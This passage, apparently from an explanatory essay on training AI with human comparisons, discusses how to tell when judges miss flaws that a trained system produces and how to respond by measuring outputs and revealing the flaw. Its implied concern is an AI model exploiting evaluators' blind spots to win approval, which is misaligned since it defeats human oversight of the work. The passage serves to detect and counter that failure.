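Most of these signs can have an innocent cause. Judges who miss more planted flaws may just be tired, and a new style of chair may need hidden joints. A developer who sees one of these signs should measure some of the approved outputs before collecting more comparisons. If the measurements confirm that the judges are missing a flaw, the judges need to see something new that reveals it before they judge again, as they did when OpenAI drew the white lines. If nothing can make the flaw visible, that part of the reward has to be based on the measurement.
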